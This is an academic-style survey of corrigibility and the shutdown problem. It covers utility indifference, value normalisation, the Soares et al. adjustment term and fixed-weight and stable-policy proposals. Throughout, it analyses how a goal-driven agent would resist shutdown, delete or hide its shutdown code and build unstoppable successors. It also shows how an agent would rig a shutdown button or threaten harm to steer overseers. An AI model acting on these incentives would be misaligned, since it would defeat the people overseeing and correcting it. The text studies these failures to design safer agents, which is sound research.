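# Utility indifference and value normalisation as fixes for corrigibility, and the agent that drops its safety term

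## Why an agent with a goal has reason to resist being switched off

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and the difficulty behind it. An agent that pursues a goal competently will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. Two closely related fixes try to remove that reason. Value normalisation rescales the agent's goals so that the best outcome it can attain has the same value under each goal. Utility indifference adds a compensating amount of utility so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Both fixes alter the scores that the agent gives to outcomes, and both depend on which alterations change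 its choices.

### Expected utility and its free scale

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each outcome is if it performs the act. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it stays dry and the walker has free hands. Rain has a probability of 0.6, so leaving it has an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker takes the umbrella.

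Doubling every score and adding 3 makes taking the umbrella worth 13 and leaving it worth 11, so taking it is still the better choice. More generally, if each new score is x times the old one plus y, with x positive, then the expected utility of every act changes in the same way, and the order of the acts stays the same. But changing the spacing of the scores can change the choice, even when the outcomes keep their ranking. With scores of 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10, leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4.

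A single goal's scores have no natural unit or zero. This matters only when someone joins two goals into one function, such as a goal for running and a goal for stopping. Adding a thousand to every score in the stopping goal doesn't change which actions are best under that goal alone. But in the joined function, it gives the agent a strong reason to get itself into the situation where the stopping goal applies.

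### Why a maximiser protects its goal

In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because an unplugged robot plays no more games (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it, and that it puts the chance of unplugging at one in ten. Leaving the plug unguarded is then worth 900 expected wins. If guarding the plug removes the danger but takes time in which the robot would have won 20 games, guarding is worth 980, so the robot has reason to do it without any fear of death. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and adds that readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things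 can take it to mean that machines act as if they did.

An agent has the same reason to resist a change to its goal. A chess robot whose goal was changed to playing draughts would win fewer chess games, so the change is a loss by its present goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) treats both cases as instances of an "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that certain intermediate aims help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. A program can copy itself, and if a copy with the same goal carries on, losing the original does little to set back that goal.

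*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges possible changes by its present utility function will not choose to modify that function. The result assumes that the agent foresees what a change would do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formally distinguishes forecasts that account for the effect of self-modification on the agent's later actions from forecasts that ignore it. An agent whose forecasts ignore this effect may leave its goal unprotected because it does not see the danger.

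Bostrom also lists exceptions, and one bears directly on stop buttons. An agent has reason to discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. Omohundro mentions the same case and thinks it unlikely. But a part that applies only after someone presses a button is a natural candidate for discarding. An agent that still counts that part of its goal would also weigh how much it stands to lose by discarding it, and a large enough loss would justify the resources needed to keep it.

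One way to make the "wide range" of goals precise is to imagine drawing a utility function at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) does this with a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that even randomly selected desires produce a bias towards preserving those desires. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that, for most reward functions, the best policy tends to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, and many models represent shutdown as such a state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts the mathematics but points out that much more argument is needed to establish human disempowerment, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture.

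Thorstad (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many final goals, possibly including respect for human preferences. Self-preservation can serve one of these goals without serving the whole set, and the convergence argument does not specify which goals the agent has or how it weighs them. This seems to be a sound criticism of anyone who predicts from that argument alone that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to treating shutdown as a design problem, because designers need a stop button mostly for cases where they gave the agent the wrong goals, and their mistake may be that they left out respect for human preferences.

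### Why the stop has to be part of the goal

A programmer can make a simple system stop without changing its goal by writing a function that halts the program when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues consider this straightforward, but it becomes difficult when an agent can read and rewrite its own code.

*Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, describes a program that searches for ways to make paperclips and has an added shutdown function. The search still ranks plans by how many paperclips they produce. If the program correctly models what the shutdown function does, it will find that deleting the function leads to more paperclips than keeping it, and it may also try to hide the deletion. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about code that swaps one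 utility function for another when a button is pressed. Before the swap, the agent still evaluates outcomes with the first function, and the swap would lead to worse outcomes by that measure, so by default the agent removes the code.

Forbidding the agent to edit itself does not help much. Omohundro considers an agent built with a "revulsion" to changing its own code, and replies that the agent would treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to run the computations that it cannot run itself, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and change that instead. Omohundro was arguing that nobody can keep such systems from improving themselves, but the argument also applies to shutdown, because an agent that may not delete its shutdown function can still build another agent without one.

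Arbital's remedy is to give the agent the goal of shutting down when someone presses the button. The agent's utility function then has one part for worlds where nobody has pressed the button and another for worlds where somebody has. An agent with that goal would keep its shutdown routine, and would write one if it had none. Soares and colleagues set out to model whether the two parts can be combined in one utility function.

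### The three-step model

The model has three steps. The agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether they pressed it and may include other information, such as the result of a coin toss. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. One utility function, U(a₁, o, a₂), scores the whole sequence.

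The agent plans backwards. For every first action and observation it finds the second action that scores highest, written A₂(a₁, o). It then chooses the a₁ with the largest value of

Σ p(o; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)),

where the sum runs over the possible observations and p(o; a₁) is the probability of observing o after taking a₁. That probability depends on a₁, and this is how manipulation enters the model. Cutting the button's wires, or talking the programmers out of pressing it, is a first action that moves probability from one group of terms in the sum to another.

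The programmers start with two functions. The normal goal, U_N, is what the agent should pursue while the button is unpressed. Soares and colleagues treat it as a first attempt that may be flawed, so they don't trust it. The safety term, U_S, rewards shutting down properly once someone has pressed the button. In the simplest version, it gives the agent's second action one value if that action counts as shutting down and a lower value otherwise. In the fuller version, it also depends on the first action, because an agent could first build a machine that ignores the button and then switch itself off.

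Soares and colleagues take U_S, the utility function meant to make the agent shut down, as given, and concede that this is unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through putting up a building when the signal comes, letting go of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site first would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* adds a worse case, an agent that uses all the matter in the universe to make sure nobody ever accidentally turns it back on. Scoring all outcomes equally doesn't solve the problem, because such a function favours no action, and the agent's machinery might keep running by inertia and do harm. The function has to produce a harmless shutdown in a capable agent, one that would make paperclips if given that goal instead.

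With U_N and U_S in hand, the aim is to combine them into a U that meets five requirements:

1. When someone presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. The agent has reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
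5. Otherwise, the agent pursues U_N.

Requirements 2 and 3 concern incentives, so even an agent that lacks the means to block the button fails requirement 2 if it would do so given the chance. Requirement 3 is needed because an agent that gains from a press but cannot reach the button might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it. Thorstad drops this requirement, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That argument concerns an agent that has noticed a danger, whereas requirement 3 is aimed at one that creates a danger to get the button pressed.

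Thornley's three-part version of the problem omits requirement 4, so an agent could satisfy it and still leave its work to machines that nobody can stop. More recent papers still assess their proposals against the full list. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that its agents meet requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5 in a single-step setting. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that its method meets the same four but needs an extension to meet requirement 4.

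Soares and colleagues chose to study a shutdown button because shutdown is a crude form of correction, and a small model of it shows the incentives that any correction would face. They did not expect anyone to fit real machines with such a button. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses some regret about the framing. It says the real subject was an agent that takes one more yes-or-no answer from humans into its preferences without tampering with the answer. It also grants that programmers cannot simply write a utility function into a modern AI, but compares the model to a physics exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, since anyone who cannot solve the exercise will have more trouble with a real hill.

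### The objection to added penalties

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of keeping U_N and subtracting points for bad behaviour, with separate penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button and building agents without buttons. Suppose an agent maximises U and believes that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, U*. By the standard of U, the agent does better if the programmers go on thinking that U is what they wanted. A penalty for deception leaves that incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to look for some exotic way of influencing the programmers' beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues argue that nobody should build a system that runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare the approach to repairing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract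 the heating coil, which no sensible designer would do.

Hudson gives an example of an agent heading for a target on a grid. Its path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. With no added penalty or reward, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. With a penalty for refusing, it detours to disable the requests. With a reward for accepting, it loops back to trigger requests it would not otherwise have received.

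On a grid this small, the designer can solve the problem by penalising both the refusal and the detour. Hudson argues that this method fails once the designer cannot list every channel, or the agent notices one that the designer missed. Neither paper proves that penalties must fail, but the objection becomes stronger as the agent's range of actions grows.

If penalties are ruled out, the solution depends on how U combines U_N with U_S, especially in the first step, before the button is pressed. During that step, the agent maintains or neglects the button, rewrites its own code and writes software for other machines. The 2015 paper's own candidate adds a compensating utility term that keeps the agent indifferent to the press. This satisfies requirement 1, but the agent still won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to make its successors stoppable. The question for every proposal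 is therefore whether U_S still affects what the agent does before the press.

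## 2010 to 2014: giving running and stopping the same value

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posed the problem in a short technical report, *Utility Indifference* (2010). In its example, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. This gives little protection against a very capable AI, which would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong asked how the AI would behave if it didn't care whether the explosives went off but was otherwise unchanged.

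*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post by Armstrong on the discussion site LessWrong, gives numbers for this case. An attempt to take over fails 1% of the time if the AI ignores the observer, and 2% of the time if it also has to overpower or distract the observer, because the extra steps add risk. Suppose a successful takeover scores 1 and any failure, including an explosion, scores 0. If the explosives are almost certain to go off unless the AI deals with the observer, ignoring the observer is worth almost nothing and dealing with the observer is worth 0.98. Now suppose an explosion also scores 1. Ignoring the observer is then worth 0.99, so an AI that tries to take over does so without touching the detonator, and the observer can destroy it.

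### Armstrong's offset

Setting that score by hand requires knowing how much a takeover is worth to the AI, and anyone who knew that would do better to make the takeover itself worthless. Armstrong wanted a correction that would work even on a utility function too complicated for people to understand. His correction relies on a random event, X, ideally a quantum measurement, placed between the button and the explosives. The explosives almost certainly go off if X is 1, and they don't go off if X is 0.

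Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Write U₁ for the utility the AI expects in those worlds if X = 1, and U₀ for the utility it expects if X = 0. Worlds with X = 0 keep their scores. In worlds with X = 1,

new score = old score − U₁ + U₀.

If the AI expects a score of 5 when X = 1 and 80 when X = 0, the correction adds 75 to every score in the X = 1 worlds, so both results are worth 80 on average. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X then no longer depend on how probable X = 1 is. Engineers can therefore make that probability very high without giving the AI a reason to interfere. They should not make it exactly 1, because U₀ would then be an average over impossible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

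Convincing the AI that the button will never be pressed would have much the same effect. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) gives two reasons against doing so. First, "the button will never be pressed" is hard to define in basic terms, whereas a random event on a wire is easy. Second, giving a highly capable reasoner a false belief could have unpredictable and dangerous effects.

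Arbital calls the 2010 report the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, and restates its offset as the best attainable U_N minus the best attainable U_S. Armstrong's formula instead uses one utility function and compares the AI's expectation of it in two cases. The AI in the explosives story needs no goal of stopping, because the explosives stop it. Arbital's version allows for an agent that has to shut itself down and therefore needs such a goal.

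One reader of the LessWrong post argued that designers who can read an AI's utility function can check whether it favours the outcomes they want, and that designers who can't read it can't correct it either. Armstrong replied that knowing a utility function is different from knowing what it will lead to, and that the correction doesn't require anyone to predict the results. Another reader said the AI would still have reason to worry about every other countermeasure, such as someone cutting its power. It would keep looking cooperative until it could survive them all, so ignoring the explosives would change the outcome very little. Armstrong accepted that the difference might be small but thought it might buy some time. This second objection is strong when people have many separate ways to stop the AI and the correction covers only one, but weaker if every way of stopping it depends on X.

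Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button, and may dismantle it if it needs the raw materials. In the comments on the LessWrong post, he adds that a reward promised only for X = 1 has no influence on the AI, because the correction cancels it. So even in this first version, anything good or bad that is specific to the stopped case doesn't affect what the AI does beforehand. Armstrong also warns in the 2010 report that an AI that redesigns itself might not keep the correction, or might keep it but undermine its purpose in some other way.

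### The plain switch

The simplest way to combine U_N with U_S is to apply U_N if the button is unpressed and U_S if it is pressed, with no correction. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) points out that an agent with this utility function would want its successors to have it too, since a successor that kept pursuing U_N after a press would score badly by that function.

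Suppose that stopping properly is worth 100, failing to stop is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 0.5. Losing the ability to stop would then lower the agent's expected utility by 50, so the agent would give up some utility from its normal work to avoid that. Here the safety term does influence what the agent does before the press, but it also gives the agent a preference about whether the press happens.

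Soares and colleagues prove this for the simplest version of U_S, where the value of stopping is a single fixed number. For any action that makes a press less likely but hinders normal work, the agent prefers that action to carrying on as usual if the value of stopping is low enough (Theorem 1). The agent also prefers an action that makes a press more likely if the value of stopping is high enough (Theorem 2).

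Suppose that normal work is worth 100 and that interfering with the button costs 1. The chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it resists and 0.9 if it seeks a press. The cost comes out of normal work, so it counts only if the button stays unpressed. The expected utilities are:

| Value of stopping | Leave the button alone | Resist a press | Seek a press |
|---|---|---|---|
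| 0 | 50 | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 300 | 200 | 119.1 | 279.9 |

When stopping is worth 0, resisting gives 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, compared with 50 for leaving the button alone. When stopping is worth 300, seeking a press gives 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 300 = 279.9, compared with 200 for leaving the button alone. When stopping is worth 100, the agent gets 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, so anything it gives up to change the odds is wasted. In this simple setting, Soares and colleagues set the value of stopping to the most the agent could get from U_N with the button unpressed.

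*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino game to show that this reasoning isn't specific to shutdown. An attendant puts $100 in a red box and $100 in a blue box, and will toss a coin to decide which one the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75% in return for taking $10 out of the blue box. The player should refuse, because accepting would lower the game's expected value from $100 to $97.50. If the boxes held different amounts, the player might gain by paying for better odds.

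The theorems apply to any action that changes the odds of a press but hinders normal work, and some of these actions are harmless. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. This makes a press less likely but hinders normal work, as cutting the wires would. Equal values remove the agent's interest in changing the odds in either way, so it would need another reason to reassure the programmers.

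The values don't have to match exactly, but the margin can be very small. In the example, the agent gains by resisting if stopping is worth less than 97.75, and by seeking a press if stopping is worth more than 100.25. If interference lowers utility by 0.01 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 99.9775 and 100.0025. The more easily an agent can influence its programmers, the more precisely the designer has to set the value. The designer also has to set it before the agent runs, when, as Arbital points out, nobody can foresee the best policies the agent will find.

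### Why a fixed value works only for a moment

Suppose the designer correctly sets the value of stopping at 100, but a setback then cuts the value of normal work to 40. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, while seeking a press is worth 0.1 × 39 + 0.9 × 100 = 93.9, so the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. If a windfall instead raises the value of normal work to 500, leaving the button alone is worth 300 and resisting is worth 459.1, so the agent has an incentive to prevent a press.

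Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wins the lottery. It may start out indifferent, but it won't stay indifferent once it has more to lose. In an imaginary conversation in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a computer scientist suggests scaling the two utility functions so that the AI expects the same utility from each. The reply is that this can work "for a single moment, but not much longer", because an AI that suffers a setback would press the button to collect the utility from shutting down.

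Designers could reset the value periodically, but this would only shorten the periods when it is wrong. An agent could also act on a windfall before anyone else noticed it.

New information can make the two values unequal even if nothing in the world changes. In another of the *Pedagogical Guide*'s games, the attendant tosses a coin and hides it under a cloth. A blue box holds $100 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, and a red box holds $50. The player gets the red box if anyone presses a button within five minutes, and otherwise gets the blue one. While the coin is hidden, each box is worth $50 to the player. Once the attendant lifts the cloth, the player wants someone to press the button if the coin shows tails, and wants to prevent a press if it shows heads.

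Armstrong's first attempt at the offset had this problem. It took one average over all worlds with X = 1 and one over all worlds with X = 0, regardless of their histories. According to the LessWrong post, Nick Bostrom found the flaw. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. Two have X = 0 and are worth 2 and 0, and two have X = 1 and are both worth 0. The X = 0 worlds average 1 and the X = 1 worlds average 0, so the correction adds 1 to each X = 1 world. The AI then learns something that rules out the second world in each pair. It now expects 2 if X = 0 and 1 if X = 1, so it has a reason to prevent X = 1.

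This is why the final version compares only worlds with the same history. If the first world in each pair follows one history and the second follows another, the correction adds 2 in the first history and nothing in the second. The AI then values the two results equally in either history, and no observation before X can change that. But someone has to sort the possible worlds by history. Armstrong concedes in his report that humans probably can't do this, and that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

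### Goals that a user might choose

An agent that takes its goal from a user has a similar incentive. Suppose it could score 0.9 out of 1 on goal A and 0.6 out of 1 on goal B, and will be scored on whichever goal the user picks. It gains 0.3 by steering the user from B to A. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent might influence the answers it gets, such as asking leading questions, choosing whom to ask, or waiting until people are tired.

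Dividing each goal's score by the best the agent can attain makes both goals worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by steering the user. But if the agent later finds a way to satisfy B to 0.75, the old divisor makes B worth 1.25, and the agent has a reason to steer the user towards B.

"Value normalisation" is a convenient name for this kind of rescaling, but the papers don't use it as a fixed term. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* refers to scaling utility functions, while Armstrong's 2010 report uses "rescales" for a correction that adds a constant. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has a section on normalising utility values, but its purpose is to add up different people's values fairly. Following the principle of one person, one vote, each person contributes between 0 and 1 to the total. This limits each person's influence on the total, but it would leave goal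 A at 0.9 and goal B at 0.6.

In Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or that it should value deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for guidance first. Suppose it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

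Normalising the two goals makes one cake worth 1 and each death worth a third. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 0.5, whichever answer the agent expects. The agent now has a reason to ask and no preference between the answers. This is an improvement, but the agent would value an answer just as highly if it got it by asking a leading question.

No fixed normalisation works in one variation of the problem. The agent knows that it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cakes and deaths, and that it will learn which is easier before it acts. Without guidance on which is moral, it expects to score 1.5 by making whichever is easier. If a reliable source tells it that the harder option is the moral one, it expects to score only 1, so it has a reason to avoid hearing this. Before the agent learns which is easier, cakes and deaths are interchangeable,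 and the best attainable score for each is 2 on average. Dividing both by 2 changes the expected scores to 0.75 and 0.5, so the agent still prefers not to be told.

Armstrong proposes a condition on the agent's beliefs instead. The agent's actions must not change the probability it expects to assign to any goal later, whatever fact is assumed to be true. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with the rule that a rational reasoner can't expect new evidence to shift its beliefs in a predictable direction. The condition removes the agent's reason to seek or avoid particular answers, but Armstrong concedes that it isn't clear how to build such an agent. In a footnote, he suggests starting with estimated probabilities and normalising those, but doubts that this would work in general.

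Some influence on people's goals may be welcome, which makes the problem harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person whose reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for them, can change under an AI's influence. Depending on the interpretation, the same mathematical model can describe an AI drawing someone into conspiracy theories or exerting an influence that seems desirable. If no single policy is best under all the reward functions the person might have, designers have to choose which of those functions the AI should serve. Normalisation sets how much success under one goal counts against success under another, but it doesn't settle which goals the agent should serve.

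In *Proper value learning through indifference*, a 2014 post, Armstrong extends the offset from explosives to a switch between any two goals by compensating the agent for the change. Someone who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity, and thinks a donation to Oxfam does a tenth as much good, would lose £9 worth of value by switching. If somebody else gave £9 to the malaria charity, the donor could switch without loss. An AI can be compensated directly in utility.

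When an agent changes from goal v to goal w, the formula adds the score the agent would have expected under v if its goal had stayed the same, and subtracts the score the agent now expects under w. Armstrong had first tried subtracting the score the agent expects under v after the change instead. That fails even when w is v with 10 taken off every score. The two goals lead to identical behaviour, so the added and subtracted amounts cancel, but the agent ends up 10 worse off and resists the change.

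Subtracting w's own expected score fixes this and also removes the gain from steering the user. Goal A contributes 0.9 − 0.9 and goal B contributes 0.6 − 0.6, so the agent expects the same total from either choice. Because the formula uses the expectations at the time of the switch, earlier setbacks and windfalls don't affect the balance. But an agent that knows it will soon pursue w has no reason to prepare for it, because anything it does now to raise w's expected score raises the amount subtracted by just as much.

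## 2015: a payment that keeps the agent indifferent, and the bets it invites

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's offset to an agent that has to shut itself down. They started from the plain switch and added a payment to the agent's score after the button is pressed. The payment depends on the agent's first action, so it changes with the agent's prospects, unlike a fixed value of stopping.

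### The adjustment term

The combined utility function is

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o contains no press,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o contains a press.

The payment f is the adjustment term:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The vertical bar means "given". The first expectation averages U_N over the observations in which the button stays unpressed, weighted by their probability after a₁. If someone presses the button, the agent receives this average as a bonus. It equals the utility the agent could have expected from normal work without a press, so the agent loses nothing by being stopped. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the score the agent expects under U_S, so the agent doesn't gain from a press either.

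Suppose, as before, that stopping properly is worth 100. If a setback cuts the value of normal work to 40, then f is 40 − 100 = −60, and a press is also worth 40. If a windfall raises the value of normal work to 500, then f is 500 − 100 = 400, and a press is also worth 500. In a longer task, the agent needs a separate bonus or penalty for each possible history so far.

Calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, because that determines how much it scores by U_S. This behaviour can be worked out before f is known, so the definition is not circular, even though the agent acts on U and U contains f. When the agent picks its second action, its first action is already in the past, so f(a₁) is the same number for every a₂. Adding the same number to every score leaves the choice unchanged, so the agent's behaviour after a press depends only on U_S.

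### What the agent ends up maximising

Take any first action. Write p for the chance of a press after it, N for the expected U_N given no press, and S for the expected U_S given a press. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects N. If somebody does, it expects

S + f = S + (N − S) = N.

Its expected utility for the action is therefore

(1 − p) · N + p · N = N.

The chance of a press and the safety term have both dropped out. Three theorems follow. After a press, the agent picks its second action exactly as a maximiser of U_S would, so it stops when told (Theorem 3). Of two first actions, it prefers the one with the higher N (Theorem 4). It picks its first action exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it believed nobody would press the button (Theorem 5). If nobody presses it, the agent continues to pursue U_N.

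In the earlier example, resisting a press and seeking one each reduce normal work by 1 unit. Both have an N of 99, and leaving the button alone has an N of 100, so the agent leaves it alone. This holds for any value of stopping and any effect on the odds of a press, so nobody has to set the value of stopping within a narrow range.

The payment makes a press worth exactly as much as no press, so the agent plans as if a press can't happen. It doesn't need a false belief to do so, and may correctly put the chance of a press at 90%. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a game in which a player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss then decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match whatever is in the red one, so the player should put all $100 in the red box. Someone who saw only that choice might think the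 player was certain of getting the red box, but the player knows the chance is a half.

### Managing the news

Under Theorem 4, the agent won't give up any N to make a press more or less likely, which seems to satisfy requirements 2 and 3. But N is an average over the cases without a press, so the agent can raise it by changing which cases are included.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

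| First action | Chance of heads, given no press | N |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | 1 | 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so N is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the payment brings the agent's expected score up to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin is as likely to land tails as before. It would still build the arm if doing so used up 4 units of normal work, because N would then be 6. So the agent sometimes gives something up to change the odds of a press, in the ordinary sense. Theorem 4 rules this out only if what the agent gives up leaves it with a lower N.

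The trick depends on the agent acting before it learns how the coin landed. If it had already seen tails and the payment accounted for that, a press would be worth 0, the same as no press. An arm that responds to the coin lets the agent commit in advance.

The better an outcome would be, the less the agent is deterred by how unlikely it is. Suppose the agent can do safe work worth 100, or gamble everything on a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000. The gamble's expected value is only 0.001. But if the agent also arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, N is 1,000, and it takes the gamble. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might cause its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

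An agent that can't reach the button can still get people to press it. It can commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that its overseers shut it down. The agent doesn't value harm or shutdown, but the threat of harm serves its plan because people reliably react to harm by pressing the button.

Good news creates the opposite incentive. If an arm is already set to press the button on heads, leaving it in place gives an N of 0 and removing it gives 5, so the agent removes it. Programmers can have the same effect as the arm. They may intend to press the button if the agent achieves something that scores very highly on U_N but that they consider a disaster. The button exists for cases like this, but the agent has an incentive to change the programmers so that they would no longer press it.

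The name for this behaviour comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1981 criticised evidential decision theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". That theory ranks each act by how good the news of having done it would be, even if the act is only a sign of a good outcome and doesn't cause it. Soares and colleagues note the resemblance and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might remove the problem, an idea that later work on causal indifference takes up.

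Armstrong's original offset is less vulnerable to this problem, because an agent that can't influence the random event after the button can't make its bad luck coincide with one of that event's results. But the agent still plans as if the unlikely result were certain, so it would accept a bet in which it gains a little if that result occurs and loses everything otherwise. Soares and colleagues mention such bad gambles as a remaining fault of Armstrong's version.

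### Fixing the weights

Arbital describes a way of combining the two goals without any payment. Until someone presses the button, the agent scores each action a by

0.75 · E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press; a].

These weights don't depend on the real chance of a press, so the agent has no reason to change that chance for its own sake. The safety term also keeps its influence. If an action lowers U_N by 1 and raises U_S by 10, the weighted total changes by −0.75 + 2.5 = 1.75, and the agent takes the action. This agent would accept some loss to stay able to stop, which the indifferent agent never does.

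But the agent can still manage the news by tying the button to events it doesn't control. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits. If the agent does nothing about the button, the first half of the formula comes to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If it takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid hits, then the asteroid misses in every case where the button isn't pressed, and the first half comes to 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent acts as though this commitment had reduced the chance of a hit from 99% to 25%. Similarly, it would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

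Fixed weights do prevent a simpler failure. With the plain switch, an agent facing the asteroid might want a press just because a hit counts for less under U_S than under U_N. Under fixed weights, the agent gains nothing by moving probability from one goal to the other. The link between the press and the bad event remains, and setting the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 would only change the odds the agent acts on.

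### Looking for a stable action

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that replaces the arbitrary weight with the real probability of the button being pressed. The agent treats this probability as fixed while it compares actions, but it can choose only an action that produces that probability.

Arbital first considers a version that keeps the ordinary conditional averages, but this version also fails in the asteroid example. Suppose a hit is equally bad under both goals, and the agent starts with the chance of a press fixed at 10%. Its best plan is to press exactly when the asteroid hits, which seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 10%. But the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting, so under this plan the real chance of a press is 99%. If the fixed figure is updated to 99%, the best plan is to press exactly when the asteroid misses, which seems to reduce the chance of a hit to 1%.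 The real chance of a press is then 1%, so the agent goes back to pressing when the asteroid hits, and neither plan is stable.

The rule that Olah and Taylor actually proposed, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, differs in two ways. It allows the agent to choose at random between actions, and it replaces the conditional averages with a button state imposed from outside. Let d be the agent's policy, which gives a probability to each action, and let d′ be any alternative. The alternative's score is

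V(d′; d) = Σ p(b; d) · E[U | do(b); d′],

where b is either "pressed" or "unpressed" and do(b) means that something outside the agent's control puts the button in that state. The chance of each state comes from d, while the outcome comes from d′. A policy is optimal if no alternative scores better when the chances come from the policy itself. A standard result in mathematics, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that at least one such policy exists.

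The post illustrates the rule with four actions. Making ten paperclips causes someone to press the button.

| Action | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | No press |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Press |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Press |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | No press |

If the button is sure to stay unpressed, making ten paperclips is best, but that leads to a press. If the button is sure to be pressed, shutting down at once is best, but then nobody presses it. No single action is stable, so the only optimal policy mixes these two, each with probability one half given these scores.

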